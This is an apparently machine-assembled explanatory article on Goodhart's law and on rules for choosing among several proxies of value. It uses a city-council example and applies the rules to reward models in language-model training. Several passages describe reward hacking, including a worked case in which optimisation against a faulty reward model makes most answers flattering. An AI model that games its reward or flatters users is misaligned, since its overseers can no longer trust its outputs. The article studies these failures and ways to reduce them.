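# Choosing well when several measures of value agree only on ordinary cases

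## Why measures that agree on ordinary cases diverge under selection

Governments, firms and software developers often cannot measure what they want, so they choose using a score that usually tracks it. A university that wants good science counts citations, and a school system that wants learning counts exam marks. Such a score can work well for years and then mislead once people select strongly for high scores. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in monetary policy in 1975. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

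Several measures of value are often available, and they agree on nearly all the options people have compared. They disagree about the unusual options that a wide search finds, so the chooser needs a rule for combining them. This problem arises in statistics, machine learning and moral philosophy. Researchers have proposed averaging the measures, choosing for the worst case among them, subtracting a penalty where they disagree, and considering only options on which they still agree. How much any of these rules can help depends on why the measures disagree.

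### A city with four plans

Suppose a city council wants to choose a plan for its residents' welfare. It has three measures of welfare: income (P), satisfaction (Q) and health (R). All three come from one survey of residents, and the council has put them on one scale. Exactly one of them is the true value, but the council does not know which.

| Plan | P (income) | Q (satisfaction) | R (health) | Highest minus lowest |
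|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, the status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| X | 30 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Y | 8 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The three measures are equal on S and differ by one point on Z. All of them rank Z above S, by two or three points, so a council that had only ever compared plans like these would have no reason to care which measure it used. The choice of measure matters once plan X is an option. A council that maximises P picks X, which gains residents 25 points over the status quo if income is the true value, but loses them one point if satisfaction is and three if health is. Maximising Q leads to Y, while maximising R leaves Y and Z tied.

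The *true value* is what one cares about, and a *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for it. *Ordinary cases* are the options people used to build or check the proxies. A *value hypothesis* is a possible account of the true value that fits the evidence from ordinary cases. The council has three, one for each column. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a choice favors high scores. Picking the plan with the highest P from 10,000 plans applies more selection pressure than picking it from four.

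Much of the experimental evidence comes from research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which uses several technical terms. A *reward model* is a network that developers train on human comparisons to score a language model's outputs. *Best-of-n* means drawing n candidate outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. The *reference policy* is the system's behaviour before optimisation, used as the baseline for measuring departures. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of ln(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π, and it is zero when the two are the same. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand candidates.

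### Selecting for error

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model selection as a threshold, where a regulator allows only those states of the world whose proxy score is at least c. They distinguish four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can then fail. "Causal" failure requires an intervention, such as a teacher altering grades, which raises the scores without adding any learning. "Adversarial" failure requires other agents, who may exploit the metric for their own aims. "Regressional" and "extremal" failures arise from selection alone, and these are the ones that apply when a council only picks from a list.

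In the regressional case, the proxy equals the true value plus random error. A plan with a very high score probably has both a high true value and an error in its favour, so the score overstates its value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

Suppose that over all the plans a city might consider, a proxy U and the true value V are jointly normal (bell-shaped), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation r. A plan with proxy score u then has an expected true value of r × u. Let r be 0.9, which is very high for a social measurement. The best of 1,000 plans by the proxy scores about 3.24 on average, so its expected true value is 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, while the plan with the highest true value averages about 3.24. With a million plans, the figures are 4.37 and 4.86. The expected shortfall between the chosen plan and the best one grows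 from 0.32 to 0.49, though the chosen plan's expected true value also rises.

If U and V have correlation r, they rank two random plans in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 86 percent at r = 0.9. But as the number of plans grows, the probability that both rank the same plan first falls toward zero for any correlation below 1.

The best-known informal account of this divergence is Lewis's (2014) *Why the tails come apart*, an essay first posted on the forum LessWrong. Lewis observes that the players with the fastest tennis serves on record are very good, but are not the very best players of their time. He accepts that taking one quality too far often has hidden drawbacks, such as neglect of the rest of the game, but argues that the divergence would appear without them. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent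 of each other. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, about 500 are three above. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness is likely to be found among the 500, but not among the ten. That person's total of five beats the total of four for a typical member of the most intelligent group, so the richest person is usually very intelligent but seldom the most intelligent.

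Lewis also calculates that with a weaker correlation of 0.5, an option that scores +4 standard deviations on one measure has an expected score of +2 on the other. (He labels the 0.5 "R-square", but the calculation works for the correlation, which accounts for only a quarter of the variance.) His practical lesson is that the option with the highest estimate is probably not the best one but is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better. This holds when every option's score has an error of the same size. If plan X's score is much noisier than plan Z's, it must be lowered more to correct for the error, which can change the order of the two.

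*Photons = Tokens* (2026) considers best-of-n selection, which picks the candidate with the highest proxy score out of n. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, the paper puts the gain in proxy score roughly in proportion to √(2 ln n). A share r² of that gain is true value and the rest is error, where r is the correlation between proxy score and true value. At r = 0.9, 81 percent of the gain is real, however large n is. Someone who takes the proxy score as the value achieved therefore overestimates it by a fixed proportion, but is still better off for having searched.

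A comment under *Why the tails come apart* describes another effect, Berkson's paradox. If a diagonal line cuts off the top right corner of a scatter plot of two positively correlated measures, the points in that corner will look *negatively* correlated. The commenter's example is the SAT, the American admissions test. Students at the same school tend to have similar totals, so those with better mathematics scores have worse verbal ones, although the two scores are positively correlated in the whole population. A council that studies only its shortlist may likewise conclude that income and satisfaction conflict, when most of the conflict comes from how it drew up the list.

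### Leaving the tested range

Regressional error alone would hardly explain plan X, which two of the three measures rank below the status quo. The extremal case fits better, because the relation between proxy and value held in the data people had, but selection leads to options for which nobody had checked that relation.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a proxy that fits ordinary cases can fail outside them. In the first, the proxy rests on too simple a model. Suppose that value equals u − u³/900, where u is the proxy score, and that analysts have only seen scores between 5 and 8. In that range the cubic term is between 0.14 and 0.57, small enough to be lost in survey noise, so "value equals u" seems to fit. At u = 30 the cubic term is 30, and the value is zero. In the second, the relation itself changes past some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once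 the wind exceeds the gauge's design range, so the link between measured wind and damage changes above that speed. More data from calm days will not correct the gauge, whereas in the first case better data from the ordinary range might at least show signs of the curve.

An Alignment Forum contributor who posts as Unnamed uses basketball to contrast the two mechanisms. Taller men tend to be better players, but a randomly chosen seven-foot man is probably good but below professional standard, which is an example of regression to the mean. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and would have struggled to play at all. Someone studying ordinary players would not have predicted this from the correlation between height and ability.

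*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how bad this can become with a very capable optimiser. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe, and does worse than if it had acted on no information, unless the designers have specified the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. The paper also gives a milder result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on present performance, provided a soft constraint keeps behaviour close enough to a baseline distribution. This does not guarantee that the proxy already in use is suitable, or show where to set the constraint without knowing the true reward. In experiments with reward models, true quality has risen under mild optimisation and then fallen while the proxy score kept climbing.

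### How heavy the tails are

Even random error alone can do more than cause a shortfall if very large errors are common enough. We can write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V, and consider only options with U above a high threshold t.

If both parts are normally distributed, each further step from the mean is much less likely than the one before. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being at least five above. The most likely way to reach a very high sum is therefore for both parts to be fairly large, so selecting for higher U keeps increasing V. This changes when the parts have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than an exponential. Once a heavy-tailed part is very large, a slightly larger value is almost as likely. High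 sums then come almost entirely from one part, nearly always the one with the heavier tail.

If the error has a tail lighter than an exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value of options above the threshold t rises without limit as t grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the value, the expected value may rise at first but then falls back to its average over all options. With independent error it never falls below that average, because a higher V always makes it easier to clear the threshold. The worst outcome in this model is therefore that selection does no better than picking at random. How bad that is depends on the average option, which is tolerable in a list drawn up by a competent planning office but not in a set of arbitrary rearrangements of the city.

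In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out particular cases, tracking the correlation between proxy and goal *within* the selected group as selection tightens. If the error is exponential and the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected goal value reaches a plateau. With an average error of 0.1, their formula puts the plateau at 0.90, compared with an unselected mean of 0.5. If the error instead follows a power law, whose extremes are far more frequent, the expected goal value climbs, peaks and drops back to 0.5, and for part of the way the correlation in the selected group is negative. This happens because a power-law error that must be large to clear the threshold typically overshoots by an amount proportional to its size. Poor options need larger errors to be selected, so they end up with higher scores.

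El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough limit on selectivity, which is that keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/r² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is nearly half of all candidates at a correlation r of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumed distributions. When the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, they find in one numerical case that selection becomes counterproductive only near the top one in four million, whereas the rough limit would have been one in 256.

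Falling correlation is also an uncertain warning sign. In the normal case, the correlation among the selected options falls slowly to zero while their expected value keeps rising. The correlation falls partly because the selected scores vary so little. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the expected value still rises, and reserves "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

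### What independence assumes

Independent error is as likely to inflate the score of a terrible plan as that of a superb one. A clerk's typing mistakes fit this description reasonably well, but the errors of a survey that measures income and misses ill health fit it poorly, because the plans that score highest may do so by sacrificing people's health. A reviewer who judges proposals well until one is written to manipulate him makes the same kind of error as the survey.

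Even small departures from independence between error and true value matter. Suppose true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measure adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. An option that scores t then has an expected true value of t/5, so selecting for higher scores always raises expected true value. Now suppose the measure is improved so that the error stays the same for options with V between −1 and 1 and disappears for all others. Very high scores now come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, because excellent options no longer have errors that could raise their scores. As scores rise, the expected true value levels off at 1 instead of continuing to increase, so hard selection gives worse results with the more accurate measure.

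El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal can fall without limit. The measure's error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is greatest where the goal is worst. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls toward minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at every level of the goal would not reveal this problem.

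They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user, with a measure that is wrong only about how strongly past content shapes the user's present taste. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that the measure ranked first had a true score of 986, while the best available version had a true score of 56,539. They rightly decline to treat such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an ordinary modelling mistake can produce dependent, heavy-tailed error that nobody assumed in advance.

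Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that goal and error are independent, and solve two cases. When goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This keeps rising with m as long as a + c is positive, which is the same condition as a positive correlation between proxy and goal over all options. So in the jointly normal case, a proxy that will lead to worse outcomes at the extremes is already negatively correlated with the goal in ordinary data. In the other case, the goal is exponential and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so heavy tails are not a complete guide to danger once error and goal depend on each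 other. In their survey of earlier work, they credit Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) with showing that a penalty on KL divergence does not prevent reward hacking under heavy tails.

The council most needs to know the tail of the error and how the error depends on value. Both are properties of plans like X, but the council's records consist of plans like S and Z. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating both from a limited and biased sample as an open problem.

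### Accounts of the good

Moral theories are related to one another in a similar way. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander (2018) applies Lewis's argument to happiness. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But which countries are happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries lead when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotion, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are. Two people may have learned the word "happy" from the same clear examples and attached it to slightly different things without noticing.

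Alexander then makes the same claim about ethics. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all favour giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But given unlimited power over the world, they would build futures with almost nothing in common. Alexander doubts that "tails" is still the right image here. Someone with an exceptional grip at least has a strong arm, whereas the believer would consider a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue an abomination. He prefers the image of a San Francisco Bay Area train map, on which several lines share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the bay. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the essay starts with a regressional example and ends with an extremal one.

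Guzey objects in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated across the whole range, since a meaningful life involves constant struggle against adversity. If so, happiness is a bad example, because the two would conflict in ordinary lives too. The point about moral theories still holds, because it rests on those theories agreeing about charity and theft.

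People who believe in independent moral facts still face this problem if they cannot tell which theory states those facts. They are then in the council's position, with several hypotheses about value that the familiar cases cannot separate. Alexander, however, thinks the problem troubles only people like himself, who hold that morality comes from our own conception of it, because believers in moral facts can simply do what is right. On his own view the position is odder, because there may be no correct column in the table to discover.

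One commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* proposed scaling the rival value functions until they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choosing the action whose lowest expected score across those functions is highest. Another refused to answer questions about extreme cases and wanted to steer the world so that such cases seldom arise.

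## Averaging the proxies

The simplest way to combine several proxies is to average them. Under the *mean rule*, the chooser picks the option with the highest average proxy score. Philosophers usually discuss a weighted version, which weights each value hypothesis by the chooser's credence in it (a degree of belief between 0 and 1). If the credence in hypothesis Vᵢ is pᵢ, the expected value of option x is the sum of pᵢ × Vᵢ(x) over all the hypotheses. The mean rule is the case in which all the credences are equal.

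For the city council, plan X averages 12 points, Y 10, Z 7.33 and the status quo 5. The council therefore picks X, even though X scores below the status quo on satisfaction and health, because its income score of 30 makes up for those low scores. X stays in first place unless the council's credence in income falls below 27 percent, with the rest split equally between satisfaction and health.

### Independent errors

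Averaging works best when every proxy measures the same thing with its own random error. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average of k proxies has an error variance of σ²/k. If four such proxies each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, and everything is normally distributed, their average has a correlation of 0.97. For a council choosing among 1,000 plans, using the average instead of a single proxy raises the expected true value of the top-scoring plan from 2.92 to 3.15 standard deviations above the mean. The expected value of the best available plan is 3.24.

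Averaging also shrinks heavy-tailed errors, but their tails stay heavy. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³. For the average of five proxies to be off by more than a large t, one of the five must usually be off by more than 5t. This makes such errors about 25 times rarer than with a single proxy, but their probability still falls only as 1/t³. If the true value has a much lighter tail, strong enough selection will again find mostly errors.

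The council's problem is different because P, Q and R are rival accounts of welfare, not noisy readings of one quantity. If income is the true value, X is worth 30, and the average of 12 is a poor estimate. Averaging may still be a reasonable bet for a council that finds the three accounts equally plausible, but adding a fourth account would not bring the average closer to the truth.

### A theorem about averaged reward models

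Developers sometimes optimise a language model against an *ensemble* of several reward models whose scores they combine. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging works under certain conditions. They consider training that maximises expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where λ is the KL penalty and a small λ means strong selection pressure. The optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

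The paper first derives an exact expression for what a faulty proxy costs. Let r* be the true value of an output and N the proxy's error, which is the proxy score minus r*. Training on the proxy instead of on r* loses this much expected true value:

Cov( r*, w × (1 − e^(N/λ) / E*[e^(N/λ)]) )

Here w is the factor by which training on r* would change an output's probability. The covariance is over outputs of the reference policy, and E* is the average over outputs of the policy trained on r*. If the proxy is too high by the same amount everywhere, the fraction equals 1 and the loss is zero. Otherwise the error affects an output's weight exponentially, so an error of 3 multiplies the weight by about 20 at λ = 1 and 163,000 at λ = 0.25.

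Suppose that 99.9 percent of the reference policy's outputs are ordinary answers worth 1, and 0.1 percent are flattering answers worth 0. A reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the flattering ones a 3. After optimal training, 0.7 percent of answers are flattering at λ = 1, and 75 percent are at λ = 0.25. If the developer averages this model with three others that score both kinds correctly, a flattering answer gets 0.75, less than an ordinary one, and the share of flattering answers at λ = 0.25 drops to 0.04 percent. If all four models make the same mistake, the share stays at 75 percent.

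The theorem on ensembles covers the favourable case, in which n reward models are drawn independently from a distribution whose mean equals the true value at every output, and all scores lie within fixed bounds. As n grows, the true value reached by training on the models' average approaches what training on r* would reach at the same λ. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/2), so halving the guaranteed bound on it takes four times as many models.

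The proof has two steps. First, the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true value times the proxy's root-mean-square error, averaged over the reference policy's outputs. Second, averaging n independent, unbiased models divides that error by √n.

The constant can be enormous. For scores between −B and B, the proof gives e^(2B/λ)/λ, which is 7.4 when B and λ are both 1, but 4.9 billion when B is 1 and λ is 0.1. If the standard deviation and the error of a single model are both 0.5, the bound at λ = 0.1 is uninformative until the ensemble has about 370 quadrillion members. Real losses may be far smaller than this bound, but the flattery example shows why it has to grow so fast as λ shrinks. Because the reference policy seldom flatters, the faulty model's root-mean-square error is only 0.095, yet training on it at λ = 0.25 makes three quarters of the answers flattering.

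The theorem relies mainly on the premise that the models are right on average at *every* output, including outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Averaging copies of a network trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds removes the differences caused by the seeds, but not errors in the comparisons. If the raters preferred confident answers to correct ones, a larger ensemble only reproduces that preference more closely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

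Independence is easy to obtain, but hard to combine with the premise that the models' common mean is correct. Given one fixed dataset, models trained with different seeds are independent, but their common mean includes any errors in the dataset. If we instead treat data collection as part of the random process, the mean over all possible datasets might be correct, but models that share a dataset are no longer independent. Collecting fresh comparisons for each model would satisfy both premises, provided that the raters had no bias in common.

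Developers can meet the last premise, boundedness, by cutting off scores at some limit. But when an output's true value equals the upper limit, any model that scores it too low pulls the average below that value, because no model can score it too high to compensate.

The theorem also describes perfectly optimised policies, which some training methods don't produce. On a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated a maximum reward gain of 2.76. Best-of-n achieved 2.72, while the two reinforcement learning algorithms they tried achieved at most 2.12. They did not test ensembles, but in other researchers' experiments averaging has reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

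### Units and zero points

An average is only meaningful if the measures share a unit. The council put its three measures on one scale. Suppose it now doubts that scale and instead gives the worst of the four plans 0 and the best 1 on each measure. Y then averages 0.71, Z 0.46, X 0.33 and S 0.20. The council now picks Y instead of X, although the order of the plans on each measure is unchanged. The 25 points of income between S and X now count for as much as the 6 points of health between X and Y.

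Rescaling by range also makes the choice depend on plans that nobody would pick. For example, we could add a plan W with 5 points for income and −10 each for satisfaction and health, so that no plan does worse than W on any measure. W widens the ranges of satisfaction and health, so differences in them count for less. X then averages 0.75 and beats Y, which stays at 0.71.

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty call this difficulty the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. One moral theory may count welfare and another violations of rights, and neither provides a way to convert between the two. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless. Others propose rescaling each theory's values to have the same range, or the same variance, across the options. Equal variance also leads the council to Y. A common objection to both proposals is that they give a theory on which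 little is at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is at stake.

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) touches on the algebra of adding utility functions. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which choices maximize it. If we know two utility functions only up to such changes, their sum is not a definite utility function, because their relative scale is not fixed.

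Reward models have a similar problem with their zero point. They are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies for that prompt. If a developer averages the models' scores to compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant has no effect on the comparison because it raises every average equally. But it can affect the result if the developer takes the lowest score in the ensemble or treats the spread between models as disagreement. The models then need a common zero, such as the score each gives to a fixed reference answer.

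The mean rule can fail when the data contain no comparisons between two groups of answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe datasets in which raters compare answers that use a search tool only with each other, and do the same for answers from memory. Adding M to every score in the first group and subtracting M from every score in the second fits the comparisons equally well. With M = 1 and λ = 0.5, this shift multiplies the odds of a tool-using answer by e⁴, or about 55. Averaging many reward models will not correct it, because their training data contain no information about the gap between the groups.

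### The optimizer's curse

As with a single proxy, the highest average tends to overstate what the chooser will get, even when the proxies have common units and independent errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and analysts estimate each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a chooser who trusts it will get 0.85 less than expected, on average. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty alternatives. The effect weakens as the true values move further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

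Their remedy is Bayesian. The chooser starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true values before any analysis, and describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives a corrected estimate for each option, the posterior mean, and the chooser takes the option for which this is highest. With a normal prior of mean m and variance τ², and a normal error of variance σ², an estimate v becomes

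m + (v − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The correction pulls every estimate toward the prior mean m, and pulls noisier ones further. Suppose the council's experience with past plans suggests a prior with mean 5 and variance 9, and it treats the average scores as noisy estimates. The analysts put the error variance at 36 for plan X, 4 for Y and 1 for Z. X's estimate of 12 is 7 above the prior mean, and the correction keeps a fifth of that difference, which gives 6.4. Y goes from 10 to 8.5 and Z from 7.33 to 7.1, so Y is now first and X third.

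The curse disappears if the prior and the error model are correct. The original estimates are unbiased for a *given true value*, but the council doesn't know the true values. A posterior mean is the expected true value given everything the council has seen. Picking the highest one uses only that same information, so the chosen plan will, on average, be as good as the council expects, however many plans it considered.

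One could then argue that a chooser needs no extra rule of caution, because the probabilities already contain all the uncertainty and any rule that departs from maximising expected value gives up some expected value. *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, accepts that an ideal agent, whose beliefs captured all the available information about its goals, would do best by maximising expected utility and would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed.

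### When expected value spreads its bets

Armstrong defends expected value in several essays. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he imagines an agent with a budget of 1,000 to invest in 1,005 variables. People certainly care about five of these. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. Each further unit invested in a variable achieves less than the one before.

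Suppose that investing x in a variable raises it to √x. An agent that ignores the uncertain variables puts 200 into each of the five, for a total true value of 71. An agent that maximises expected value gives each uncertain variable a weight of 0.1, because people care about a tenth of them. It puts about 67 into each of the five and 0.67 into each of the thousand uncertain ones, for a total of 122. People are much better off with the second agent, even though it spends two thirds of its budget on variables that each probably do not matter.

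The result depends on the diminishing returns. If each unit invested always achieved the same amount, the agent would put the whole budget into the five known variables and nothing into the hundred others that people care about. The council's X is such a case because the mean rule values the thirtieth point of income as much as the third point of health. If welfare depended on the logarithm of each score instead, expected value would rank Y first, Z second and X third.

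Abram Demski, another AI researcher, replies to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argues that credences give only a weak incentive to hedge. A hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the chooser trades its points for those of other hypotheses, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. If an object that works as both would be larger than either, the agent makes only paperclips or only staples, so one hypothesis scores nothing. Demski concludes, on a first analysis, that the true hypothesis is guaranteed consideration only if its weight is above one half.

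Both sides qualify this. Demski notes that plausible hypotheses all fit the same evidence, so it should be somewhat hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. A commenter on his essay argues that a hypothesis needs less weight if its value falls steeply when a key ingredient is missing, because the chooser will then avoid losing that ingredient. But a council can rely on this only if it knows which ingredients are key and has built that knowledge into the hypotheses.

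### What the prior has to contain

*All I know is Goodhart* shows how much an agent's choice depends on what it knows about the proxy's error. Suppose the true value is the proxy plus an unknown difference W. If W is as likely to take any given form as its exact opposite, the two cancel in the expectation, and the agent maximises the proxy just as it would if it were certain the proxy was correct.

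Armstrong then adds the knowledge that maximising the proxy does more harm than following some default policy. If maximising raises the proxy by C over the default, W must fall by more than C. This rules out many forms of W without ruling out their opposites, so the symmetry breaks and the agent no longer just maximises the proxy. A more powerful agent can achieve a larger C, so the restriction is tighter for it. A commenter objects that the restriction concerns only one policy. The agent can look for a quite different policy that also scores very high on the proxy, and unless W has a known structure, the harm done by the first policy is little evidence about the second.

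Demski objects more generally that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong value functions is itself slightly wrong. The mixture may withstand more selection pressure than any of its parts, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited pressure. The Bayesian guarantee usually requires one of the hypotheses to be exactly true. In the discussion under the essay, a defender of Armstrong's approach replies that one can define the right values as the output of a stated procedure and make the set of hypotheses large enough to include them. Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function to include.

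He puts more trust in calibration, which means correcting estimates using their track record. Someone who has often seen high estimates turn out too high should stop accepting them at face value. But calibration needs a track record, and there is hardly any for extreme values. *AISC team report* makes the same point about priors. The best-looking actions usually lie far from the ones designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior about how reliable the proxy is there.

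The effect can be large. Suppose again that true values have mean 5 and variance 9. One analyst believes that a proxy's error is always normal with variance 1. Another believes this of 99 percent of plans, but thinks the error has variance 400 in the other 1 percent. For a plan with a score of 7, both get a posterior mean of 6.80. For a plan with a score of 30, the first analyst gets 27.5 and the second gets 5.55, because the second concludes that such a score is almost certainly a gross error. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If the second analyst is right, a council that checks 50 ordinary plans to settle the matter still has a 61 percent chance of finding no gross errors.

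## Choosing for the worst case

Averaging needs probabilities, and a council that cannot tell how common gross errors are has no sound way to set them. Worst-case choice, or *maximin*, works without them. The chooser lists the value hypotheses worth taking seriously, finds each option's lowest score across the list, and picks the option whose lowest score is highest. If H is the set of hypotheses, the rule picks the option x with the largest value of

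min V(x), taken over all V in H.

In the city example, the lowest scores are 5 for the status quo, 2 for X, 8 for Y and 7 for Z, so the council picks Y. X's 30 points for income no longer make up for its 2 points for health, because only the lowest score across the hypotheses counts. In Demski's example of paperclips and staples, a maximin agent makes some of each, because making only one kind could score zero.

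### What the rule guarantees

If the true value is one of the hypotheses in H, the chosen option is worth at least its lowest score across H, so Y is worth at least 8. If all the hypotheses also give the status quo the same score, the chosen option is at least as good as the status quo. This is because the council could have kept the status quo, whose lowest score is 5, and the rule selects another plan only if its lowest score is higher.

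This argument uses no probabilities, and its guarantee is the same whether the council compares four plans or searches a million. But it requires each hypothesis to assign every plan its exact value. If the scores contain random errors, a wide search will find plans that all three measures happen to overrate, and the optimizer's curse applies again.

H does not have to contain the true value exactly. If the true value differs from some hypothesis in H by at most e at the chosen plan, the guarantee weakens by e. Closeness on ordinary plans is not enough, because the chosen plan may be extreme.

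The scores must also be comparable, including their zero points, which did not matter for an average. Suppose the analysts add 30 points to every satisfaction and health score. Income is now the lowest score of every plan, so the council maximises income and picks X. It can prevent this by scoring each plan by its gain over the status quo, S, whose own gain is zero under every hypothesis. Y's lowest gain is 3, Z's is 2 and X's is −3. Changing the units cannot turn a gain into a loss, so the chosen plan is no worse than the status quo even if the council gets the relative units wrong. The units can still affect which of several improvements it picks.

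### An axiom for caution

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case approach as a general theory of statistical decisions. He compared the statistician's problem to a game against nature, which picks the state of the world least favourable to the statistician.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a more flexible version, *maxmin expected utility*. The chooser has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution and judges the option by the lowest result. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if following this rule, for some utility function and some set of distributions.

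Most of the axioms resemble those of ordinary expected utility theory. The one that expresses caution is *uncertainty aversion*. If a person is indifferent between options f and g, she likes any mixture of the two at least as much as either:

if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f, for every α between 0 and 1.

A person names a colour and wins 100 if a ball drawn from an urn has that colour. The urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and she thinks the share of red could be anything from 40 to 60 percent. Betting on either colour is worth at least 40 to her. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth 50. Someone who maximised expected utility with a single probability, and was indifferent between the two colours, would gain nothing from the coin.

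Averaging and worst-case choice are the two extreme cases of this theory. If the council's set contains only the distribution with equal credences, the council follows the mean rule. If the set contains every distribution over the three hypotheses, then for any plan, one of them puts all its weight on the hypothesis under which that plan scores lowest, so the council follows maximin. An intermediate set contains every distribution that gives each hypothesis a credence of at least c. At c = 0.2, X is worth 8.0 and Y 9.2. The council prefers Y when c is below 0.25 and X when c is above it.

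### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage, another statistician, discussed a different rule called *minimax regret*. The regret of an option under a hypothesis is how much worse it is than the best option under that hypothesis. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Minimax regret is not always cautious about extreme options. On the council's raw scores, the largest regrets are 25 for the status quo, 10 for X, 22 for Y and 23 for Z, so the council picks X. Y does badly because it gives up 22 points if income is the true value. The rule counts a missed gain the same as a loss, so a suspiciously high score on one measure makes X more attractive. If the council instead rescales each measure by its range, the largest regrets are 1 for the status quo and X, 0.88 for Y and 0.92 for Z, so it picks Y. Rescaling can change the choice because regret depends on each measure's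 unit, although adding a constant to a measure never changes regret.

Regret also depends on options that nobody picks. Suppose we add a plan T that scores 40 for satisfaction and 0 for income and health. On the raw scores, the largest regret rises to 36 for X and 26 for Y, and T's largest regret is 30, so the council switches from X to Y. Under maximin, the council picks Y with or without T.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to an agent whose reward function is only partly known. They compute the policy whose maximum regret is smallest and use it to decide what to ask the user next. They report that good or optimal policies often need only very imprecise information about rewards, and they argue that minimax regret leads to better policies than maximin. Their case is strongest where the agent can ask questions,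 because a large regret shows that an answer could improve the policy a lot. A council that has to choose now, and suspects that the 30 points are an artefact of the survey, has less reason to try to gain them.

### The designer's reward as evidence

All these rules need a set of hypotheses. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) derive such a set from a single proxy, the reward function the designer wrote. Their agent treats this function as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

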